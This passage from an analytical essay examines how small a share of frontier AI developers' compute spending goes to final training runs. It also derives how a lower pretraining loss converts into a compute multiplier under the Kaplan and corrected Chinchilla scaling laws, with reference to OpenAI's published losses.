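The size of the missing part is clearer for OpenAI. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the company had divided its spending on compute in 2024, when it rented practically all its compute from cloud companies. Press reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Since nobody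 outside the company knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two together and got $5 billion for R&D.

It then estimated the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5. For this model Epoch AI started from the cluster, which it identified partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low | High |
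|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The actual figure is unlikely to be at either end, because all three inputs would have to be off in the same direction. Epoch AI assumed that training GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14 million to $69 million at the example run's price per FLOP.

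All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the spending on R&D compute. The remaining $4.5 billion went on experiments, generating data, and models that OpenAI did not release. Even if GPT-4.5's final run cost the full $1.2 billion, that would be only 24% of the $5 billion. The guess about accounting makes little difference to the share spent on final runs. If OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over three years instead of two, final runs were about 8% of R&D compute, and if it was not spreading them at all, about 12%.

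The totals are less certain. They come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of the year. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

OpenAI could have been unusual, and there was no other company to compare it with until January 2026, when two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts as they sold shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared each company's spending on R&D compute over a year with the cost of the final runs for the models it released in the year beginning one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula for chip-hours, using a range of prices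 and utilisations.

Final training runs were 22.6% of R&D compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is slightly too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

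Companies behind the frontier could plausibly have much higher shares, since they can read published research, train on the output of stronger models, and skip experiments that others have already paid for. MiniMax's share fits this pattern but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu did not think three companies were enough to settle the question. If DeepSeek's share was also between 10% and 23%, the R&D compute behind DeepSeek-V3 cost about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares cover a year of releases, not a single model.

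The same public accounts, along with press reports about Anthropic, allow a comparison with everything else the companies paid for. Epoch AI collected the figures, which are given here as shares of total spending:

| Company and period | Total | R&D compute | Inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% (with other) | – |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
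| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The largest expense at all three companies is R&D compute as a whole, not the final training runs. If final runs used the same shares of R&D compute that Denain and Wu found, they made up about 10% of all spending at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai, and both companies spent more than that on staff. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap at Z.ai is too wide for this to change the result.

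The Anthropic row is the least reliable, and better numbers are now available. It is based on projections that The Information reported in December 2025, and Epoch AI calculated the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%.

### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus that an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures for the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.286 billion, compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million. Operating costs were therefore:

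$16.286 billion + $0.693 billion = $16.979 billion

Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of this. The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes, which rise in value with the company. That $72.4 billion was not spent on building anything, so it does not belong in the calculation.

So compute is Anthropic's largest cost, however the other costs are divided. It is harder to tell whether R&D compute alone is the largest. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.945 billion went to serving customers, by the filing's estimate, and that most went to R&D. Customer inference therefore cost less than $3 billion, and R&D compute cost more than $4.5 billion, or at least 26% of operating costs. If all the compute that did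 not serve customers went to R&D, R&D compute was at least 35% of operating costs.

Costs other than compute came to about $8 billion. This includes staff pay, much of which can be in shares at a company whose value is rising this fast. If pay was three-quarters of the $8 billion, it was $6 billion, roughly the same as R&D compute. Given the 2025 figures, R&D compute was probably larger than pay, but the totals alone are not enough to prove it.

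Anthropic's compute bill has grown since. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts compute at 58% of revenue in the third quarter. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue for that quarter as $16.8 billion, so the compute bill was about $9.7 billion, more than in the previous six months combined. An Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), has a similar figure, with spending rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that level would total close to $40 billion. The analysis puts the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

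In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute, about twice its revenue of $1.163 billion. The ratio fell to 55% in the first half of 2026 because revenue grew even faster than compute spending. Williams notes that Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Compute can therefore be a large share of a developer's costs whether the developer makes a loss or a profit.

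In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their compute, among other things, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and R&D driven by AI took about 12%.

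Neither number separates final training runs from other uses, and one week may not be typical. But the 12% shows how large other uses have become. If R&D took half of the third quarter's compute bill, and AI-driven work took 12% of that half all quarter, then AI-driven work cost about $580 million, about four times as much as the $140 million example run.

### How large the final runs are

Until December 2026, outsiders had little information about the size of Anthropic's final training runs. That month Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform*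 (backslashN, 2026) quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size of the example run, costs about $139 million. This is 1.6% of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year, and 0.8% of its operating costs. At half the utilisation, it would be 3.1% of the compute bill. Reinforcement learning tends to have low utilisation because the chips spend much of the time generating text, so the higher figure may be closer for models trained with a lot of it. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would lower the cost.

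Anthropic released several models during the year. Ten training runs of this size in six months would have cost $1.4 billion, or 16% of the bill, but ten is almost certainly too many. Developers often continue training an existing model and release the result under a new version number, in which case the shared training should count only once.

The disclosure covers most but not all of the models. Vladimir Nesov, a forecaster of compute trends who replied to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. His estimates assume that the first version of Fable used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost $417 million at the example price, or 4.7% of the half-year bill. He guesses that the next model, whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost about $2.1 billion,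 a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter, or 5% of a year's spending at the same rate.

These are an outsider's guesses, and such guesses can be far off. Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models, at least three times what the disclosure implies for the ones it covers. He now attributes the difference to a smaller model, fewer training tokens and less efficient use of the chips than he had assumed.

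A model's FLOP count may also leave out compute used to train another model that it learned from. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, which gives a better result than training the smaller model alone with the same compute. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned from Mythos in this way. If it did, Opus 4.8 owes some of its quality to the training of Mythos, and 10^26 FLOP understates the compute needed to produce it from scratch. Including that compute would raise training's share of the total cost somewhat, but could not raise it from 2% to more than half, because the final training run of Mythos is itself a small part of the total.

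### Experiments are training too

Someone who believes that training is the main cost can accept all of these figures and still object to how they divide the budget. Much of what a developer calls research is training models. Before a final run, researchers train small models to compare methods, then larger ones to see whether the results hold up, and sometimes full-sized ones that are never released. These runs use the same arithmetic as the final one, so a method that lowers the compute needed for a given loss can make all of them cheaper. The relevant share would then be all R&D compute, which was 42% of Anthropic's spending in 2025, rather than the few per cent spent on final runs.

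This is mostly right, and it changes what one should multiply by 1%. But not all R&D compute goes to training. Denain and Wu include generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Running and testing models also takes compute, as do AI agents that do research. A better way of pretraining doesn't directly save compute on any of these.

Idle chips are another cost that a better method does not reduce. Denain and Wu point out that engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. A dollar of research compute therefore buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training, so final runs make up a larger share of a company's FLOP than of its spending. If final runs reach 40% utilisation and other R&D reaches 20%, the final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 would account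 for about 17.5% of its R&D FLOP, which is still a small minority.

The gain also has to appear at the size of model used in the experiments. Some methods help only in very large runs, for example by preventing failures on clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and do not reduce the cost of small experiments.

The saving therefore applies to an amount between the cost of the final training runs and the cost of all R&D compute. For OpenAI in 2024, that amount was between $0.5 billion and $5 billion. If half of the other R&D compute was training that the new method would also make cheaper, the amount was $2.75 billion, more than five times the cost of the final runs.

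The objection therefore supports the importance of training efficiency, but not the claim that the final run is most of the cost. An estimate of X from the compute needed for AGI covers only the final run, even if experiments are training too. If the final run cost $10 billion and was a tenth of R&D compute, the developer would spend $100 billion on R&D compute. A 1% saving on X would still be $100 million, whatever X's share of the budget, and there might be more to save on the experiments.

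### Whether the share will hold for AGI

Recent spending does not show final training runs coming to dominate the budget. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had used less compute for the final training of GPT-5, released in 2025, than for GPT-4.5, while the company's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, and could release a better model sooner by skipping another very large pretraining run. Epoch AI expected final training compute to rise again with the next flagship model, once OpenAI had learned to use much more compute after pretraining.

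Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. If this continued while total compute spending grew threefold a year, as at OpenAI, the final run's share of compute spending would fall by 20% a year. With fourfold growth, as at Anthropic, it would fall by 40% a year. The growth rates for final runs and total spending come from different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive. The older trend seems to have held up reasonably well. It implied that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model is $2.1 billion at rental prices, or about half that for owned chips.

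The final run's share of compute is also limited because the run can use no more than all the developer's chips for as long as it lasts. If a company has the same number of chips all year and uses half of them for a three-month run, the run takes one-eighth of the year's compute. The share is higher if the company is growing and the run comes late in the year. If spending grows fourfold a year, the last quarter accounts for about 39% of the year's compute, so a run lasting that quarter takes about 20% on half the chips and 39% on all of them. For a final run to take most of a year's compute, the developer would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for more than three months. Developing a model also usually draws on more than one year of research.

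A company confident that one enormous run would produce AGI might concentrate its spending on that run, and so might a government project with no customers to serve. Cotra's range for the final run was 10% to 50% of a project's budget. The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all fall in the lower half of that range, before counting staff costs. A project that concentrated its spending more could reach the upper half.

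Serving customers and automating research both tend to reduce training's share of the cost. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. If $9 billion of that was for R&D, R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about 74% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, though the figures come from different sources and the $9 billion was a projection. Anthropic's figures don't show the same decline. R&D took about 60% of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and more than two-thirds of its compute was used for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026.

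If AI systems take over more of the research, a developer may spend less on staff and more on running the models that replace them. Compute would then make up even more of the cost of building AGI, as people who make the argument expect. But much of the added compute would be for inference. An accountant would book it under R&D, but a method that made only the final training run cheaper would not reduce it.

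The final run's share of the total depends on how much compute AGI needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute over the coming years at roughly $800 billion. A final run of 10^28 FLOP would cost $13.9 billion, less than 2% of that. A run of 10^29 FLOP would cost $139 billion, or 17%. At today's prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost $1.39 trillion, more than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute.

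## Converting a lower loss into an amount of compute

The argument about a 1% saving uses a gain measured in compute, but researchers usually observe the gain as a lower loss. They train one model with the old method and one with the new, using the same compute for each, and find that the new model has a slightly lower loss. To get the compute multiplier m, they must work out how much more compute the old method would need to reach that loss.

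Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so even a small reduction in loss usually corresponds to a large increase in compute.

### Kaplan's power law

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute. For a developer who divides compute between size and data in the best way, their law is:

loss = constant ÷ C^0.05

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, because it multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966. Multiplying the compute by ten lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

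Solving the law for compute turns the small exponent into a large one, because 1 ÷ 0.05 is 20:

m = (old loss ÷ new loss)^20

A 1% lower loss is therefore worth about 22% more compute, and a 5% lower loss is worth nearly three times as much.

This law has no lower limit on the loss, so with enough compute the loss would approach zero and the model would predict every word with near certainty. No model could do that, because a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" can continue in thousands of ways, and the earlier text often gives no clue to the name. The law can still be accurate over a limited range of compute, but it must fail somewhere beyond that range.

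### The Chinchilla law and its correction

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a law that includes the irreducible loss, E:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. Researchers choose the constants A, B, α and β to match the results of training runs. Hoffmann's team used more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

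Kaplan's results favoured putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann's team is best known for finding that the number of training tokens should grow as fast as the number of parameters. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculated that this change in how compute is divided, on its own, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

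The constants in the 2022 paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the results of 245 training runs from the position and colour of each point in one of the 2022 paper's charts. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and fitted the formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of the corrected fit |
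|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original fit had two problems. The paper rounded β to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best values, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file, and these fit much better but still not as well as the corrected ones. The original fit also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens per parameter, while the team's other two methods and the corrected fit all give about 20.

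*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original results further and found that the advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. This supports the estimated balance between α and β, which determines how fast model size and data should grow. It is weaker evidence for the estimate of E, which doesn't affect that advice but greatly affects the conversion of loss into compute.

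### Deriving the compute multiplier

The Chinchilla law has two inputs, N and D, and the conversion needs a law with only one, C. The two can be combined by assuming that the developer always chooses the best model size for the budget:

1. Since C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C ÷ 6N. A larger model lowers the second term of the law but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the third.
2. At the best size, a slight increase in N lowers the second term by exactly as much as it raises the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β.
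3. Solving this for N shows that the best model size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens to C^(α/(α+β)).
4. Putting these back into the law makes both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), so they can be added together.

The result is a law in compute alone, in which K is a constant that combines A, B, α and β:

loss = E + K × C^−γ, with γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

With the corrected constants, γ is 0.178. For the example run of 10^26 FLOP, the best choice is a model with about 1.0 trillion parameters trained on 16.4 trillion tokens, almost the same as in the example. The model-size term is then 0.032 and the data term 0.031, which makes the loss 1.88.

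Now suppose that the old method reaches the old loss with compute C and would need m × C to reach the new one. Then:

old loss − E = K × C^−γ

new loss − E = K × (m × C)^−γ

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both K and C and leaves m^γ on the right. So:

m = ((old loss − E) ÷ (new loss − E))^(1/γ)

A researcher needs to know only E and γ, not how much compute either run used. The two runs must have used the same amount, though. If they didn't, the formula gives the growth in effective compute.

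Kaplan's law is the special case in which E is zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kaplan's exponents as 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Combining them as above gives a γ of 0.042, fairly close to the exponent of 0.05 for compute.

### A 1% lower loss under each law

Suppose a new method lowers the loss by 1%, from 2.00 to 1.98. The three laws give quite different multipliers:

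| Law | E | γ | Loss above E, old and new | m | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0 | 0.050 | 2.000 and 1.980 | 1.22 | 18% |
| Hoffmann | 1.693 | 0.155 | 0.307 and 0.287 | 1.55 | 35% |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 0.178 | 0.183 and 0.163 | 1.92 | 48% |

Hoffmann's rounded constants give 1.54 instead of 1.55. The corrected fit is the best guide of the three for the text Hoffmann's team used. Kaplan's team used different text and tokens, so a loss of 2.00 in their study isn't comparable to a loss of 2.00 in Hoffmann's.

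By the same calculation, the 1% compute saving in the original argument corresponds to a very small fall in loss. From a loss of 2.00, the fall is about 0.001 under Kaplan's law, 0.0005 under Hoffmann's fit and 0.0003 under the corrected one. Besiroglu's team could read losses from the chart only to about 0.01, roughly thirty times the smallest of these.

### Why the estimate of E matters so much

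Under the corrected fit, 1.82 of the original loss of 2.00 is irreducible, so a new method can reduce only the remaining 0.18. A fall of 0.02 removes 11% of this reducible loss, compared with 6.5% under Hoffmann's fit and 1% under Kaplan's.

Correcting γ partly offsets the effect of correcting E. Putting the corrected E into Hoffmann's fit raises m from 1.55 to 2.11, and correcting γ as well lowers it to 1.92, so the two constants have to come from the same fit. Using the corrected γ but leaving out E entirely would give 1.06.

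The choice of law matters more as the loss gets lower. This table shows what a 1% fall is worth from different starting points:

| Starting loss | Kaplan | Hoffmann | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 2.50 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 1.92 |
| 1.90 | 1.22 | 1.86 | 4.3 |
| 1.85 | 1.22 | 2.25 | 105 |

At a loss of 2.50 the three laws agree almost exactly, even though one of them has no irreducible loss. This helps explain how Kaplan's law could fit its data well and still be wrong about larger models. Below that loss the laws diverge, and there is little data to choose between them. The colour scale on Hoffmann's chart runs from 5.00 to 2.00, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

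The multiplier of 105 is hardly believable as a measurement. The formula divides by the new loss minus E. That difference is 0.014, less than half the standard error of E. If the starting loss were 1.83, a 1% fall would take it below E, and the formula would have no answer. A researcher who measured such a fall should conclude that either the estimate of E is wrong for that text or the measurement is faulty.

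The uncertainty is already serious at the size of the example run. At its predicted loss of 1.88, a 1% fall is equivalent to using 7.4 times as much compute. Lowering E by one standard error reduces this multiple to 3.6, and raising E by the same amount increases it to about 120. At a loss of 2.00, the same changes in E give multiples of 1.74 and 2.20. These ranges are rough because a fit with a different E would also have a different γ, which would offset part of the change.

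E is hard to estimate because nobody can train a model with unlimited compute, so researchers have to infer it from how the loss curve flattens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the usual picture, in which the loss minus E, plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, is nearly a straight line with slope −γ. A slightly lower E with a smaller γ can give a line that looks almost as straight over the range researchers have tested. The slope can also change from one range to another, so the text treats the law as a local description.

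Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving E out. They used more than 200 published evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly methods had improved, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They couldn't estimate E well from their data, and including it made little difference to the result, perhaps because they were measuring large improvements over many years, mostly at losses well above the irreducible part. That doesn't justify leaving E out when comparing two good models whose losses differ by 1%.

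The formula itself may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with a newer one that relates model size and data differently. In one set of runs, the Chinchilla law's prediction error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The newer law was about twice as accurate inside the range, but only slightly better far outside it. A law that fits existing runs better may therefore not predict a run a thousand times larger much better.

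### Models trained on extra data

The derivation assumes that developers choose the model size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Most instead train a smaller model on more text and accept a somewhat higher loss, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that leading models are "overtrained" by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

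If a model is trained on 100 times as many tokens per parameter as is compute-optimal, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use a tenth of the optimal number of parameters and ten times the optimal number of tokens. The corrected fit predicts that this would give a loss of 1.90 instead of 1.88. A model of the optimal size could reach 1.90 with less than a fifth of the compute.

The formula for m still works if the old and new models are overtrained to the same degree, because both terms then keep shrinking at the same rate. It fails if the degree changes. Comparing an overtrained model with a later compute-optimal one could give a multiplier of 5.4 with no improvement in method, because the later model is larger relative to its training compute and would take more compute to run.

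### OpenAI's published losses

Until recently, outsiders could apply these formulas only to small or old models, because leading developers kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's series of losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post proposing shared limits on AI development. Pachocki argued that progress in predicting text is central to understanding progress in AI. He worried that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to outweigh this.

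The series covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Each loss is the pretrained base model's loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of its training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further new abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70.

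Most of the fall in loss is recent. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but scored little better, while GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2 and an unreleased model was further ahead still. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

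The steeper line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, notes that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

Kaplan's exponent gives a first estimate of what these rates mean in compute. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 corresponds to 1.6 times the effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 to 45 times. The slower rate is far below the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Scott Alexander reported for the industry. That makes sense if OpenAI was improving its models mostly through reinforcement learning in those years, since work after pretraining doesn't change the base model's loss. For the same reason, the series can't be used to estimate how much compute a better method of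 reinforcement learning would save.

### What could explain the acceleration

Broad measures of ability did not improve faster when the loss began to fall faster. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis on 5 December that could explain part of this. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and OpenAI may have relied on the two kinds of progress to different degrees in different years.

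In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a reader of METR's analysis, argues that the fall happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problems. It could then apply the research accumulated in that time all at once and use much more compute than before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Spud's date is close to the break in METR's trend, which supports this account, although gw doesn't claim to have proved it.

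If gw is right, a good part of the acceleration came from catching up, and the rate of 0.156 a year may not last. Some of the acceleration also came from larger runs, which do not save compute.

METR has also looked at the losses that Kaplan published for Anthropic. According to Techkoll, METR thinks these have probably been falling faster in 2026 too, but the change is less clear than for OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test data, so the levels of their losses cannot be compared.

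### Why the series gives no single compute figure

The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is a simple test of what the formula can do. Kaplan's law makes it worth 37 times the effective compute. The Chinchilla values of E are useless here because both are higher than every loss in the series. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so its irreducible loss must be lower. The next table keeps the two values of γ, which may not be right for code either, and tries several values of E:

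| Assumed E | m with γ = 0.155 | m with γ = 0.178 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 72 | 41 |
| 0.65 | 259 | 125 |

All of these values of E are compatible with the published losses, but the resulting compute estimates differ by a factor of almost 100. Pachocki expects losses as low as 0.68, which suggests he thinks E is lower than that, but this doesn't rule out any of the rows.

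Choosing E from what is already known about the rate of progress would be circular, because the losses were supposed to measure that rate. For example, if we assume that methods improved threefold a year for the roughly three and a half years between the models, that alone would multiply effective compute by about 47, which suggests an E of around 0.6 or higher.

Even with a reliable figure for the growth in effective compute, we would need to know the actual training compute to work out how much came from better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If effective compute grew 37-fold and the newer run used ten times as much actual compute, better methods contributed a factor of 3.7. Outsiders could also estimate E and γ for this text if they had results from several models of different sizes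 trained with the same method.

### Errors in the measured loss

The conversion magnifies small differences in loss, so it also magnifies errors. One source of error is the choice of test text. Adding more code to the training data usually lowers a model's loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix among the things developers are still adjusting, so some of OpenAI's improvement could have come from adding code.

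Patel and Han compared training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They scored their models on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training data resembled that text most. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model designs helped as much as using 3.7 times. Most of the gain therefore came from better data, whose effect is measured poorly by loss on a fixed text.

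Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cause a different error. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher. Under Kaplan's law, that would hide a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute. The tokeniser change might explain some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Reporting the loss in bits per byte would remove the problem.

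Test data can also leak into the training data. If a model has memorised 1% of the test and predicts that part almost perfectly, its average loss falls by about 1%. From a starting loss of 2.00, the corrected fit would convert this into a multiplier of 1.9, even though the method is no better. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI tests its models on internal code because public tests are often included in the internet data used for training. Private code is safer, but it can still contain passages copied from public software.

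The remaining error comes from chance. Rounding alone matters in the OpenAI series, because a loss published as 0.76 could be anything from 0.755 to 0.765. That range corresponds to a factor of 1.3 in compute under Kaplan's law, or 1.7 if E is 0.65 and γ is 0.178. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be a measurement artefact.

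A 1% saving would be hard to detect even with a much larger test. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2. The average over 10 million independent tokens then has a standard error of 2 ÷ √10,000,000, or about 0.0006, which is twice the fall in loss that a 1% saving produces under the corrected fit. Researchers can remove much of this error by testing both models on the same tokens and averaging the differences, because tokens that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. But two training runs of the same method with different random starting values also end at slightly different losses, and testing on the same tokens doesn't remove that variation.

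## Measuring a gain so that it holds at full scale

A multiplier calculated from two losses applies to the amount of compute used in the test. Researchers don't train a full-sized model twice to compare two methods, so they measure the gain on small models and assume that a large run would show the same gain. That assumption is often wrong. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, describes many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods produce larger gains in larger runs.

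### The test

A comparison that has a chance of holding at full scale goes like this:

1. Take the best method now in use as the old method, and tune its settings as carefully as those of the new one.
2. Train models with both methods at several sizes, covering at least a hundredfold range of compute, and let every run finish.
3. Fit a scaling law to each set of results. Use the same irreducible loss E for both, because E depends on the text and not on the method.
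4. Pick a loss and read off how much compute each method needs to reach it. The old method's compute divided by the new one's is m.
5. Use the curve to predict the loss of a larger run than any in the fit, then train that model and compare.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. In one version, the model starts training with fewer layers and gains more partway through, so the early part of the run takes less compute. They worked out separate settings and a separate curve for each design, because settings that suit one can make another perform worse.

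At 10^20 FLOP, the standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss. A growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves, then had the loss that its curve predicted. At that size, the standard Transformer needed 1.8 times as much compute. The curves imply a ratio of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP, but that is more than 8,000 times the compute of the 7.4-billion-parameter run used to check them.

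### Constant and changing multipliers

Whether m changes with scale depends on the exponents of the two curves. Suppose the old method has exponent γ and the new one δ, and that K and J are the constants in front. If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C ÷ m:

K × C^−γ = J × (C ÷ m)^−δ

Solving for m shows how it changes with compute:

m is proportional to C^(1 − γ ÷ δ)

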